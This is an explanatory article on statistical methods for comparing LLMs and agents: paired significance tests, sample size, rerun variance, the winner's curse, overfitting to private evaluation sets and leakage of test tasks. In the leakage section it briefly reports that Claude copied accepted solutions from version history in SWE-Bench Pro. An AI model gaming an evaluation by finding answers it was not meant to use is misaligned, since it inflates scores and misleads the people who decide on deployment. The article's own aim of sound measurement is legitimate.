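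A common shortcut replaces the exact coin-toss test by comparing (32 − 21)² / (32 + 21) = 2.28 with 3.84, the threshold for 5 percent significance. The two methods can disagree in close cases, and a lead that depends on which one is used is too weak to act on. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two small open models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The shortcut gave a probability of 4.9 percent and the exact test gave 5.4 percent.

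Kotawala also found that, across 40 comparisons of open models on a public leaderboard, a formula that treats the two scores as separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired comparison. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was largest for pairs of models that tended to pass and fail the same questions.

### Which lead matters

The raw totals mix three kinds of request. Suppose the 53 disagreements divide as follows.

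| Kind of request | Tasks | Only A passes | Only B passes | B's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 80 | 8 | 4 | −5.0 | −13.4 to 3.4 |
| Refunds | 60 | 9 | 12 | +5.0 | −9.9 to 19.9 |
| Disputes | 60 | 4 | 16 | +20.0 | 6.3 to 33.7 |
| **All, raw total** | 200 | 21 | 32 | +5.5 | −1.6 to 12.6 |

B is clearly better at disputes. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 would happen only 1.2 percent of the time. But the engineers compared the models on three groups, which gave them three chances to find a lucky split. The standard Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the probability by the number of comparisons, which gives 3.5 percent, still below the 5 percent threshold.

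Weighted by traffic, B's lead is half a point, with an interval from −6.4 to 7.4, so the test can't show which model would solve more of the shop's requests. B's advantage is clearer in the cost of failures, where it saves $64.50 per 100 requests at the shop's guessed prices, with an interval from about $17 to $112. Most of the savings come from disputes, where the models differ most.

The two measures also benefit from different extra tasks, so an engineer with time to add 50 should first decide which measure the shop will use. Disputes account for about three-quarters of the variance (the squared standard error) in the savings estimate, while order-status requests account for just over half of the variance in the traffic-weighted lead.

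### Planning the size of a set

A lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. But a measured lead falls short of the true one about half the time, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The standard error of a small lead is about √(*d*/*n*), and solving for *n* gives

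*n* ≈ 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

With the shop's *d* of 0.265, the rule gives these sizes.

| True gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 208 |
| 5 points | 831 |
| 3 points | 2,308 |
| 2 points | 5,194 |

The shop would need about 830 tasks to detect a 5-point gap reliably. With 200 tasks, it would detect that gap only about 28 percent of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the two models are equal. To estimate *d* in advance, the engineers can run both models on 50 tasks and count how often they disagree.

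Power calculators can mislead when both models are run on the same tasks. Kotawala gives the example of two models with solve rates of 65 and 60 percent and moderately similar results, which take 1,028 tasks to tell apart. Three widely used tools and formulas return the number for two separate groups, and applying the usual adjustment for paired data to that figure gives 515, about half the number needed. The tools are correct, but the adjustment doesn't fit the figure they return.

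Grading errors also increase the number of tasks needed, because they shrink the measured lead. With both error rates at 10 percent, the shop needs about 1,300 tasks to detect a true 5-point gap if *d* stays at 0.265.

Comparing more models also increases the number of tasks needed. Five candidates form ten pairs, and a team that tests each pair at the 5 percent level has a good chance of finding at least one false winner. Applying the Bonferroni correction to ten pairs multiplies the number of tasks by about 1.7. Checking the results after every batch and stopping once the lead looks significant also raises the chance of a false winner. Kotawala tried a stricter test that remains valid however often the results are checked, and it needed about 2.15 times as many questions.

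Even a large public benchmark can be too small to separate closely ranked models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

### Running each task more than once

A model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable token. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents that build web applications, two identical runs at temperature 0 gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent). When Lu and colleagues ran each model and harness three times on their public tasks, the three results were not all the same in 22.8 percent of cases.

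*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, with ten runs per configuration. The total scores of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 didn't remove the variation, because rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model picks.

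An early difference between two runs can decide which one solves a task. In a task to add a method to Django, a Python web framework, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement at typical levels of variation, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. Those runs all use the same 500 tasks, so they can show which agent is better at those tasks but don't reduce the uncertainty about how the agents would do on new ones.

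Under the planning rule, reruns would reduce the number of tasks the shop needs. Suppose each model's result changes between identical runs on 11.5 percent of tasks, as in *WatchPoint*. When a comparison runs each model once, this variation accounts for 0.115 of the shop's *d* of 0.265, with half coming from each model. Averaging three runs of each model removes two-thirds of that and lowers the number of tasks needed for a 5-point gap from 830 to about 590. Unlimited reruns would lower it only to about 470. Running 590 tasks three times takes more than twice as many runs as running 830 tasks once, so the shop should add new tasks while it has them and use reruns when good tasks are scarce.

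Reruns show which tasks are unstable. In *AgentLens* (2026), one configuration attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The shop should score each task by the share of runs that passed. Counting a task as passed if any run succeeds would reward a model for inconsistency, and customers usually get only one reply.

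Two models with the same average can also differ in reliability. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time passes all three attempts at a task about 42 percent of the time, assuming every task has the same odds. An agent that always solves the same three-quarters of its tasks has the same average but passes all three attempts on 75 percent of tasks. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 63.5 percent of tasks on a typical attempt, 76.2 percent at least once in five attempts, and 49.1 percent all five times.

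### Related tasks

All these formulas assume that each task is a separate draw. Suppose the shop's 60 disputes come from 20 incidents, such as a flooded depot or a careless driver, with three customers complaining about each. A model that misreads the depot's records will probably fail all three, so the disputes hold less information than 60 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

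design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the average number of tasks in a group, and *r* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 2, and the 60 disputes give about as much information as 30 independent ones. If the disputes in each group are identical, they give only as much as 20 would.

When groups are large, even a weak correlation between results in the same group can raise the number of questions needed. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. By the ordinary formula, 432 questions would have been enough to detect the 6.6-point gap between the models ranked fourth and fifth. But the lead came mostly from particular subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised Kotawala's estimate to 13,621 questions, more than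 the benchmark contains. That estimate applies if future questions may come from other subjects. A team whose work will always cover the same 14 can use 432.

The blind comparison of the shop's disputes has a similar weakness, because two raters judged each dispute. B won 60 percent of the 120 votes. If the votes were independent, the interval would run from 51 to 69 percent, which would put B ahead. If the second rater's votes added no information, it would run from 48 to 72 percent, which includes an even split. The true interval is somewhere between these, so the shop can't treat B's lead as certain.

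### What 20 to 50 tasks can show

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, arguing that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. The arithmetic supports this only for large effects. With 50 tasks and the shop's *d*, a gap must be about 20 points to be detected 80 percent of the time.

The smallest result that can pass the exact McNemar test at the 5 percent level is six disagreements that all favour the same model. Five coin flips all land the same way 6.25 percent of the time, and six do so 3.1 percent of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of ways to make AI agents more reliable, calculates that with its 60 tasks the test can't detect a gain of less than six tasks, or 10 percent of the set. A change that fixed 5 percent of tasks and broke none would have been detected about 8 percent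 of the time, and the study would have needed 157 tasks to detect it reliably. The planning rule also gives 157 when *d* equals *g*, the lowest value *d* can take.

A small set is more useful for finding faults than for ranking models. One refund to the wrong customer shows that the model has that fault, whatever the sample size. But a model that passes all 50 tasks could still fail almost 6 percent of similar requests, or more than 1,100 of the shop's 20,000 a month.

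### The winner's curse

The highest score in a comparison also tends to overstate the model's quality, an effect called the winner's curse. Any one model's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest score was probably raised by luck.

If two equally good models have independent errors, each with a standard error of *s*, the higher score overstates that model's true score by 0.56*s* on average. This is half the average gap between the two scores, which is 1.13*s*. The overstatement grows with the number of equally good candidates, to 0.85*s* for three, 1.16*s* for five and 1.54*s* for ten.

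Suppose the shop tests five models that would all solve 70 percent of its requests. On 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of 3.24 points, so the top score will be too high by about 3.8 points on average. The shop would report a solve rate of almost 74 percent, then see about 70 percent in the next test and perhaps conclude that the model had got worse. The overestimate occurs even if the engineers look at the results only once, and repeated tuning on the same tasks increases it.

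Using the same tasks for every model reduces the overstatement. If the set happens to be easy, all five scores rise together, which doesn't help any model win. When the scores have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The correlation between A and B is about 0.35, which reduces the 3.8 points to 3.0. At 0.92, the figure for the top two models on MMLU-Pro, they would become 1.1.

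Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study developers that test several variants of a model privately and publish the best. In their scenarios, picking the best of 27 related variants had the same effect as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. They also show that the correlation between variants is easy to overestimate. For five versions of one small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.90 between results on individual questions but only 0.46 between overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to a set of 1,319 mathematics questions and a set of 14,042 general ones, and 91 percent of its variance came from the mathematics set, where the versions differed more.

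### Correcting the winner's score

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use resampling to estimate how much luck inflates the winning model's score. They took the results of 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, drew 268 tasks at random with repeats allowed, and ranked the models on that draw. They then measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, and averaged this excess over 5,000 draws. A draw of 268 tasks is noisier than the full set, so they multiplied the average excess by √(268/500), or 0.73.

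Each draw uses fewer than 500 tasks because, if two models are equally good but one was lucky on the original tasks, the lucky one would often score higher again in draws of 500. Smaller draws are noisier, so near-equal models can change places more easily, as they would on new tasks.

The correction lowered the scores of the two models tied for the lead by 0.9 points, from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

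Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by randomly splitting each one in half 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

The correction works less well on very small sets. LiveBench's instruction-following test has only 50 tasks, so each half had 25, and the correction only reduced the average error from 7.8 points to 3.2. It can also lower the winner's score too much when the winner really is far ahead. In a simulation with true solve rates of 50 and 60 percent, the winner's score was almost unbiased before the correction, which lowered it by about 0.2 points.

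### Tiers instead of ranks

On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading models ranked first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the same draws, and the third model ranked first in 26.4 percent. The 80 percent interval for each leader's rank ran from first to sixth.

Xu and colleagues use these intervals to sort models into tiers, within which the tasks can't reliably rank the models. They start with the top model and add models in order as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The first tier had 13 models, and it grew to 29 when they required more certainty by using 99 percent intervals. When they allowed results on tasks from the same software project to be correlated, the first tier shrank to four, although 12 projects are too few for a firm estimate.

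Models are just as close together in other rankings. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on a large public leaderboard were too small to be significant, even before allowing for any private selection. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on 32 web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. The top three models on Harvest, Meta's private set, also formed a single tier.

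Tiers make the choice easier because a team can take the cheapest or fastest model in the top one. The shop's two models share a tier on overall solve rate, so the shop can choose between them on price and the cost of failed disputes, and B is better on both.

Keeping the tasks private doesn't remove the winner's curse, as Xu and colleagues point out, because the curse comes from luck in the sample, not from leaked answers. A team can avoid it by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. With 200 tasks, that would mean choosing on 100, which raises the standard error of each score from 3.2 to 4.6 points and makes the worse model more likely to win. For the shop's two candidates, the winner's curse adds at most about 1.4 points to the winner's score on average, so the shop does better to choose using all 200 tasks and expect B to score a little lower next time.

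## How a team overfits its own evaluation set

The shop's engineers could use all 200 tasks to choose between models A and B because they ran each model once and changed nothing in between. Like most teams, they will probably go on to read the 51 tasks that B failed, rewrite its instructions, run the tasks again and keep the new version if it scores higher. This leads to adaptive overfitting, in which the test set stops being a fair test because earlier results on it shaped the later candidates.

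Suppose the engineers make ten edits, none of which helps customers overall. Each edit changes the result on 20 of the 200 tasks, fixing some and breaking others by chance, so the score typically moves about 2.2 points up or down. They keep an edit when the score rises and undo it when the score falls. If later edits don't disturb earlier results, the score will rise by about nine points on average, though customers will notice no difference.

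If the engineers instead tried the same ten edits separately and picked the best one, the winner's curse would add only about 3.4 points, because they would gain from one lucky result rather than several. Hardt warned in 2015 that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in this way as engineers repeatedly use it to choose models and settings before release.

### How fast the error grows

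For a single candidate that nobody has fitted to the tasks, the chance that its score on *n* tasks misses its true solve rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). With *k* such candidates, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this limit to 5 percent and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*)

On 200 tasks, ε is 9.6 points for one candidate, 12.2 for ten and 16.3 for a thousand. These margins are worst-case guarantees, so they are wider than the usual intervals. They grow slowly with the number of candidates, *k*, because *k* appears only inside a logarithm. A team could compare a thousand fixed candidates with a margin only about a third wider than for ten.

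The formula assumes that nobody chose the candidates by looking at results on these tasks. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) compares designing every model before testing any with designing each model after seeing the results of the earlier ones. In the second case, the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*), so going from ten candidates to a thousand can make it ten times larger.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the shop has 200 requests, each with a hidden yes-or-no label for whether it should go to staff. The attacker takes four steps.

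1. Write 100 lists of 200 random yes-or-no answers.
2. Submit every list and note its score. The average is 50 percent, and a typical list lands within 3.5 points of that.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50 percent.
4. For each request, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

About 53 lists remain, and on average they are right about 52.7 percent of the time. The majority vote combines these small advantages and gets about 65 percent of the 200 labels right. With 400 lists it would get about 78 percent. On new requests it would still get 50 percent, because it contains information only about those 200 labels.

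Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of which counted towards a public leaderboard. The final answers scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the published scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is very coarse. With 4,000 labels, the proof still holds when each published score is off by as much as 1.6 points.

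An engineer who keeps every edit that happens to raise the score is combining lucky guesses, but does so more slowly than someone who submits random answers and keeps the ones that score well.

### Two ways to limit what each look reveals

Blum and Hardt's defence against overfitting, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best.

1. Choose a margin before the first run, say 3 points.
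2. Score each new candidate on the hidden tasks.
3. If the candidate beats the best reported score by more than the margin, report its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. It becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again, whatever the candidate scored.

A score between 0 and 100 can rise by more than 3 points at most about 33 times, so the engineers see only a few scores however many candidates they try. The voting attack becomes much weaker because the attacker can no longer tell a list that scored 52 percent from one that scored 47 percent.

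The Ladder's worst-case error scales with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so the number of candidates, *k*, matters little. But the guarantee is useless for a set as small as the shop's. With 100 candidates and 200 tasks (*n*), the cube root is about 0.37, or 37 percentage points, before multiplying by any constant factor. The method may still help in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

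Choosing the margin is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A candidate must beat the current best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If an edit changes 20 of the shop's 200 results, this margin is about 2.2 points, so the edit must fix at least 13 tasks and break at most 7. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest through this version, the top of the ranking barely changed.

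Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, found a weakness in the Ladder when the sample is small. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each, none of them related to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases for the leaderboard. A simulated attacker submitted one model per measurement and kept the one that produced the last improvement in the reported score. The attacker then tried adding each remaining measurement to that model, kept the last improvement again, and so on. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, while the true error was about 1, which is no better than always guessing the average. A stricter margin reduced the overfitting, as did their own variant, which reports an average over random resamples of the cases instead of the exact score. Nobody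 would make 10,000 submissions by hand, but a program that tunes prompts can easily make hundreds.

Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues published another defence, the reusable holdout, in 2015. It lets a team check candidates against the held-out tasks many times, but only through an algorithm that withholds most of the information the team would otherwise get from them.

1. Score the candidate on both the development set and the held-out set.
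2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, report only the development score. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one use from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop and collect new held-out tasks.

If a prompt scores 80 percent on the development set and 78 on the held-out set, the engineers see only the 80. If it scores 80 and 65, they see the held-out score with some noise added, perhaps 66, which shows that they have fitted the prompt to the development tasks. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the output. It keeps the engineers from learning much about any single held-out task.

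With this method, the number of safe checks grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out tasks, so doubling the set allows about four times as many. Without the method, the √(*k*/*n*) rule allows only twice as many. The method suits sets of thousands of tasks. In a set of 200, each task is worth half a point, so noise large enough to hide one task's effect would also hide some of the small gains engineers want to see.

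### Why Kaggle contestants hardly overfit

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public scores in 120 Kaggle contests with the private scores that decided the winners, and found little sign of overfitting. In theory, overfitting should have been widespread, because contestants can keep adjusting their models to their public scores.

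They looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average public score was within two points of the private one, and was as likely to be lower as higher. Five had larger gaps. One of those had not split its data at random, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap in the four busiest contests was at most about one point. A finer statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but not enough to change which submissions did well. Sculley and colleagues write that such findings "deeply surprised" them.

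Blum and Hardt had offered a possible explanation four years earlier. A contestant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model scores well above the last one is unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

More recent evidence points the same way. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text models and chose their settings on either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised the scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between random splits of the data. When every model was tuned on the test set, the ranking hardly changed. This is only weak evidence about adaptive overfitting, because the 30 settings in each run were drawn at random and no result influenced the next draw. For fixed candidates like these, the theory predicts that overfitting grows slowly.

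*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good settings. A search overtunes when it chooses a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already tried. About 60 percent of the runs showed no overtuning.

These results don't transfer easily to a private set of 200 tasks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, which is 50 times as many as the shop has. By the √(*k*/*n*) rule, the same number of looks could cause about seven times as much overfitting on 200 tasks as on 10,000. The busiest contest received 35,247 submissions, but its public test set had 249,344 examples.

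A team tuning a prompt also learns more from each evaluation run than a Kaggle contestant does. Contestants see only a total score, while the shop's engineers can read every failed conversation and write an instruction to fix it. If B fails a dispute in which a neighbour took the parcel, the engineers may add "always ask whether a neighbour accepted the delivery". That fixes the task but may slightly annoy other customers.

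### Tuning prompts on a few dozen tasks

A prompt optimizer automates this cycle. It has a language model read the failures, propose new instructions and test them, then keeps the version with the best score. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) optimized the prompts of a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. On the 24 development-set tasks, the original prompts got 15 right and two optimized versions each got 16.

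| Version | 24 development tasks | 120 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 62.5% | 53.33% |
| Optimized, starting with the sceptical agent | 66.7% | 59.17% |
| Optimized, starting with the domain expert | 66.7% | 50.83% |

On 120 new tasks, the two versions were 8.34 points apart, and one was worse than the original. A team with only the development set would have had no basis for choosing between them. The result reflects imprecision as much as overfitting, since the standard error of a score on 24 tasks is nearly 10 points. The held-out scores are also uncertain, because repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points, and the better version's lead over the original prompts was no longer significant after a correction for the seven versions Ji tried.

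Optimization on a small set can still produce a real gain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimizer also worked with 24 validation tasks. On 500 new tasks that shared no topics with the ones it had used, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The optimized prompt did better on 287 tasks and worse on 147. The gain was smaller than on the validation set because, according to the study, the prompt was chosen using few tasks and an inconsistent judge.

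*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how the size of the selection set changes the result. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on the selection set. Hu and Tang separately scored the results on 600 tasks the loop never used.

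The final score overstated accuracy on the 600 tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Most of the rewrites did harm. The first rewrite often improved a one-sentence instruction, but only 4 to 39 percent of later ones, depending on the model and task, were real improvements. In one setting, where the model sorts bank customers' messages by topic, the selection score rose 12.5 points while accuracy on the 600 tasks fell 0.6 points.

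Hu and Tang found the same thing in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer. The gains below, in percentage points, come from runs with 16 validation tasks.

| Job | Gain on the validation tasks | Gain on 600 unused tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics word problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation tasks, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But the extra tasks did not make GEPA's final prompts better. On the small set, GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts using the same amount of compute. In the self-rewriting loops, a larger set raised the smaller model's real gain on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it did not help on mathematics. So overfitting always distorted the reported gain but only sometimes led to a worse choice.

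Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a new version, and none reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the real gain on question sorting by 7 to 12 points, because the loop rejected too many good rewrites. Stricter rules may not help because the simple rule becomes stricter by itself. Once it accepts a version that scored well by luck, later candidates have to score above that version's true performance by some margin to replace it.

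### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

Since the selection score overstates the gain, a team needs other tasks to measure the real gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, while adding about a tenth to the cost of the loop. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, so a check on 64 tasks can reveal a large overstatement but can't confirm a small improvement.

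*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps more formally with a method called SIREN. When tuning ends, the team freezes a shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a pool of tasks that weren't used in tuning into two halves. Scores on the first half determine each prompt's weight, and scores on the second half measure the weighted result. SIREN repeats this with ten random splits, averages the results and calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty from selection.

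The researchers compared SIREN with the common practice of testing the whole shortlist on the pool and reporting the highest score. They used 11 open models and two tuning methods on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

Part of that gap comes from the reference, which uses the same weighting as SIREN. In these experiments, a prompt that scored 10 points higher than another got only about 11 percent more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. The best prompt may really be a point or two better than that average. A team that will deploy only the best prompt should test it by itself on unused tasks.

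*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues at Airbnb, 2026) divided its tasks into three sets to compare programs that improve an AI agent's harness. The repair set is for finding failures and trying out changes. The gate set is for choosing which changes to accept and which version to submit. The team uses the scorecard set only once, at the end. For a test of calling software tools, the sets had 100, 100 and 600 tasks. For two customer-service tests from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, they had 20, 20 and 74.

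The scorecard exposed failures that the gate had missed. On the retail test, a simple program that kept every change that passed the gate improved the agent in only 58 percent of runs. Its best run gained 23 points, but on its worst batch of tasks the agent lost an average of 13.5. Airbnb's own program, PRISM, improved the agent in every run, by an average of 14.9 points. PRISM used the gate set in every round. When the researchers let it use the set only once, at the end, its average gain on the retail test fell slightly, to 12.9 points, so the repeated use did no visible harm. As in Hu and Tang's experiments, reusing a small set mostly made the estimate unreliable and did little harm to the choice, which is why the scorecard has to be separate.

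### A procedure for the shop's 200 tasks

If the shop plans to tune the instructions for both models before choosing between them, the engineers should split the tasks into sets with the same mix of requests before running either model.

| Set | Tasks (order status / refunds / disputes) | What the engineers see | Standard error of a 70% solve rate | Gap between A and B it would detect 80% of the time |
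|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 50 (20 / 15 / 15) | Everything | | |
| Selection | 100 (40 / 30 / 30) | Total scores | 4.6 points | 14 points |
| Sealed | 50 (20 / 15 / 15) | One result, at the end | 6.5 points | 20 points |
| *All 200 together* | 200 (80 / 60 / 60) | | 3.2 points | 10 points |

Disputes from the same incident should go into the same set. If the engineers tune on two of the three disputes about one flooded depot, the third no longer tests performance on an unfamiliar incident.

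The engineers then follow these steps.

1. *Write the rule first.* Before any run, the engineers record how they will choose, just as they fix the question before a blind comparison. For example, they will deploy the version with the lowest expected cost per 100 requests on the selection set, counting the shop's guessed cost of each kind of failure plus the price of the model.
2. *Tune on the development set.* Here the engineers can read every reply and rerun the tasks as often as they like. The score means little, because they are fitting the instructions to these tasks.
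3. *Set a minimum gain on the selection set.* The Ladder's margin of one standard error is a reasonable start. If an edit changes 10 of the 100 results, it must fix at least seven and break no more than three. Hu and Tang's results suggest that a stricter rule could throw away real improvements. The margin's main benefit is that the engineers won't collect dozens of useless instructions, each of which gained one task by luck.
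4. *Log every look.* Each entry should give the date, the model, the version of the instructions and harness, the score and the decision, including for candidates that the engineers rejected. Without the rejected ones, nobody can tell whether the winner beat two rivals or two hundred.
5. *Open the sealed set once.* The engineers run the chosen version and the original instructions on the sealed tasks and report both scores. They don't use the result to choose between candidates.
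6. *Set a date for replacing the set.* The shop might do this every three months, or after 30 logged looks if that comes first. The opened sealed tasks can move to the development set, and recent requests can replace them.

Software can enforce much of this. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system in which a coding agent improves another agent's harness. The system saves every version, records each test run in a database and refuses further runs once the coding agent has used its allowance, which was eight runs in the main experiments. It also blocks the coding agent from opening the held-out tasks. People can agree to follow the same limits, but a program that runs overnight needs them enforced in code.

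When the result on the sealed set is disappointing, engineers may be tempted to change the instructions and run the sealed tasks again, but this turns those tasks into a second selection set. It helps to decide beforehand what result would stop the launch. Suppose the engineers expect a solve rate of about 75 percent and agree to stop if the chosen version passes fewer than 30 of the 50 sealed tasks. A version with a true solve rate of 75 percent would fail this check about once in a hundred launches, but one with a true rate of only 60 percent would still pass more than half the time.

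That weakness is one drawback of splitting the tasks. On all 200 tasks, the clearest finding was B's lead on disputes, where B alone passed 16 and A alone passed 4. The selection set has half as many disputes, so the same pattern would be 8 to 2, and a result at least that uneven would occur 11 percent of the time if the models were equally good. A final score of 80 percent on the sealed tasks would have an interval from about 69 to 91 percent.

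The shop handles 20,000 requests a month, so it can recover the lost precision by writing more tasks. The selection set alone would need 200 tasks to match the original test. If the engineers can't write that many, they can tune less, for example by making only a few planned changes for each model and running the selection set once.

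## Keeping the tasks secret and fresh

Splitting the shop's 200 tasks into sets limits what the engineers can learn from them, but the tasks or their answers can still end up in a model's training data or be found through its tools. A leak into training data can help only models trained after the leak, while an agent that finds an answer with a search tool benefits immediately.

Sculley and colleagues consider a task leaked once it is sent to a model, but a company can't test a model without sending it tasks. The leak doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because both models had finished training before the engineers sent them any requests. It could affect the next comparison, because A's successor may have learned from text that includes the shop's disputes.

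### How private tasks get out

Every test run sends the requests, the shop's policies and some order records to the servers of two model developers. The shop keeps the correct answers to itself unless it uses an LLM judge that needs them for grading. The judge's provider then receives both the questions and the answers.

Agents can also find answers in the company's own records. The shop's ticket system holds the reply that staff sent to each real customer, so an assistant that can search old tickets can find the solution. Claude similarly copied accepted solutions from the version history in SWE-Bench Pro. To avoid such leaks, Meta's REAP drops prompts that name their own solution.

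Tasks can leak through logs, which are easy to forget. Engineers often send each run to a monitoring service so that colleagues can read the failures, and these logs contain the task, the reply and the grader's verdict. Evaluation tools that run on a provider's servers keep copies too. OpenAI keeps data in its hosted evaluation service, along with any uploaded files, until the customer deletes them.

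People leak tasks as well. A contractor who labels replies might paste a difficult dispute into a personal chatbot account, which the company's contract doesn't cover. An engineer might put a good example on a conference slide. To meet the need for examples, Epoch AI has deliberately published 12 problems from its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the scores on its site come from the private problems unless otherwise stated.

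### What the providers promise

The main providers promise not to train on paying business customers' data by default. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API, the interface that programs use to reach its models, unless the customer has opted in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* say the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* say Google won't use paid customers' prompts or responses to improve its products.

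The exceptions are easy to trigger by accident. On the free tier of the Gemini API, Google may use prompts and responses to improve its products, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. An engineer who tries the 200 tasks on a free account would therefore let Google use them this way. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a "Development Partner Mode" that lets Anthropic train on anything the customer submits, so someone at the shop should check that it is off.

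A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days for its API, but up to two years for content that its safety systems flag and five years for data attached to feedback, such as a thumbs-down. A test set that includes attempted refund fraud could conceivably trigger a flag.

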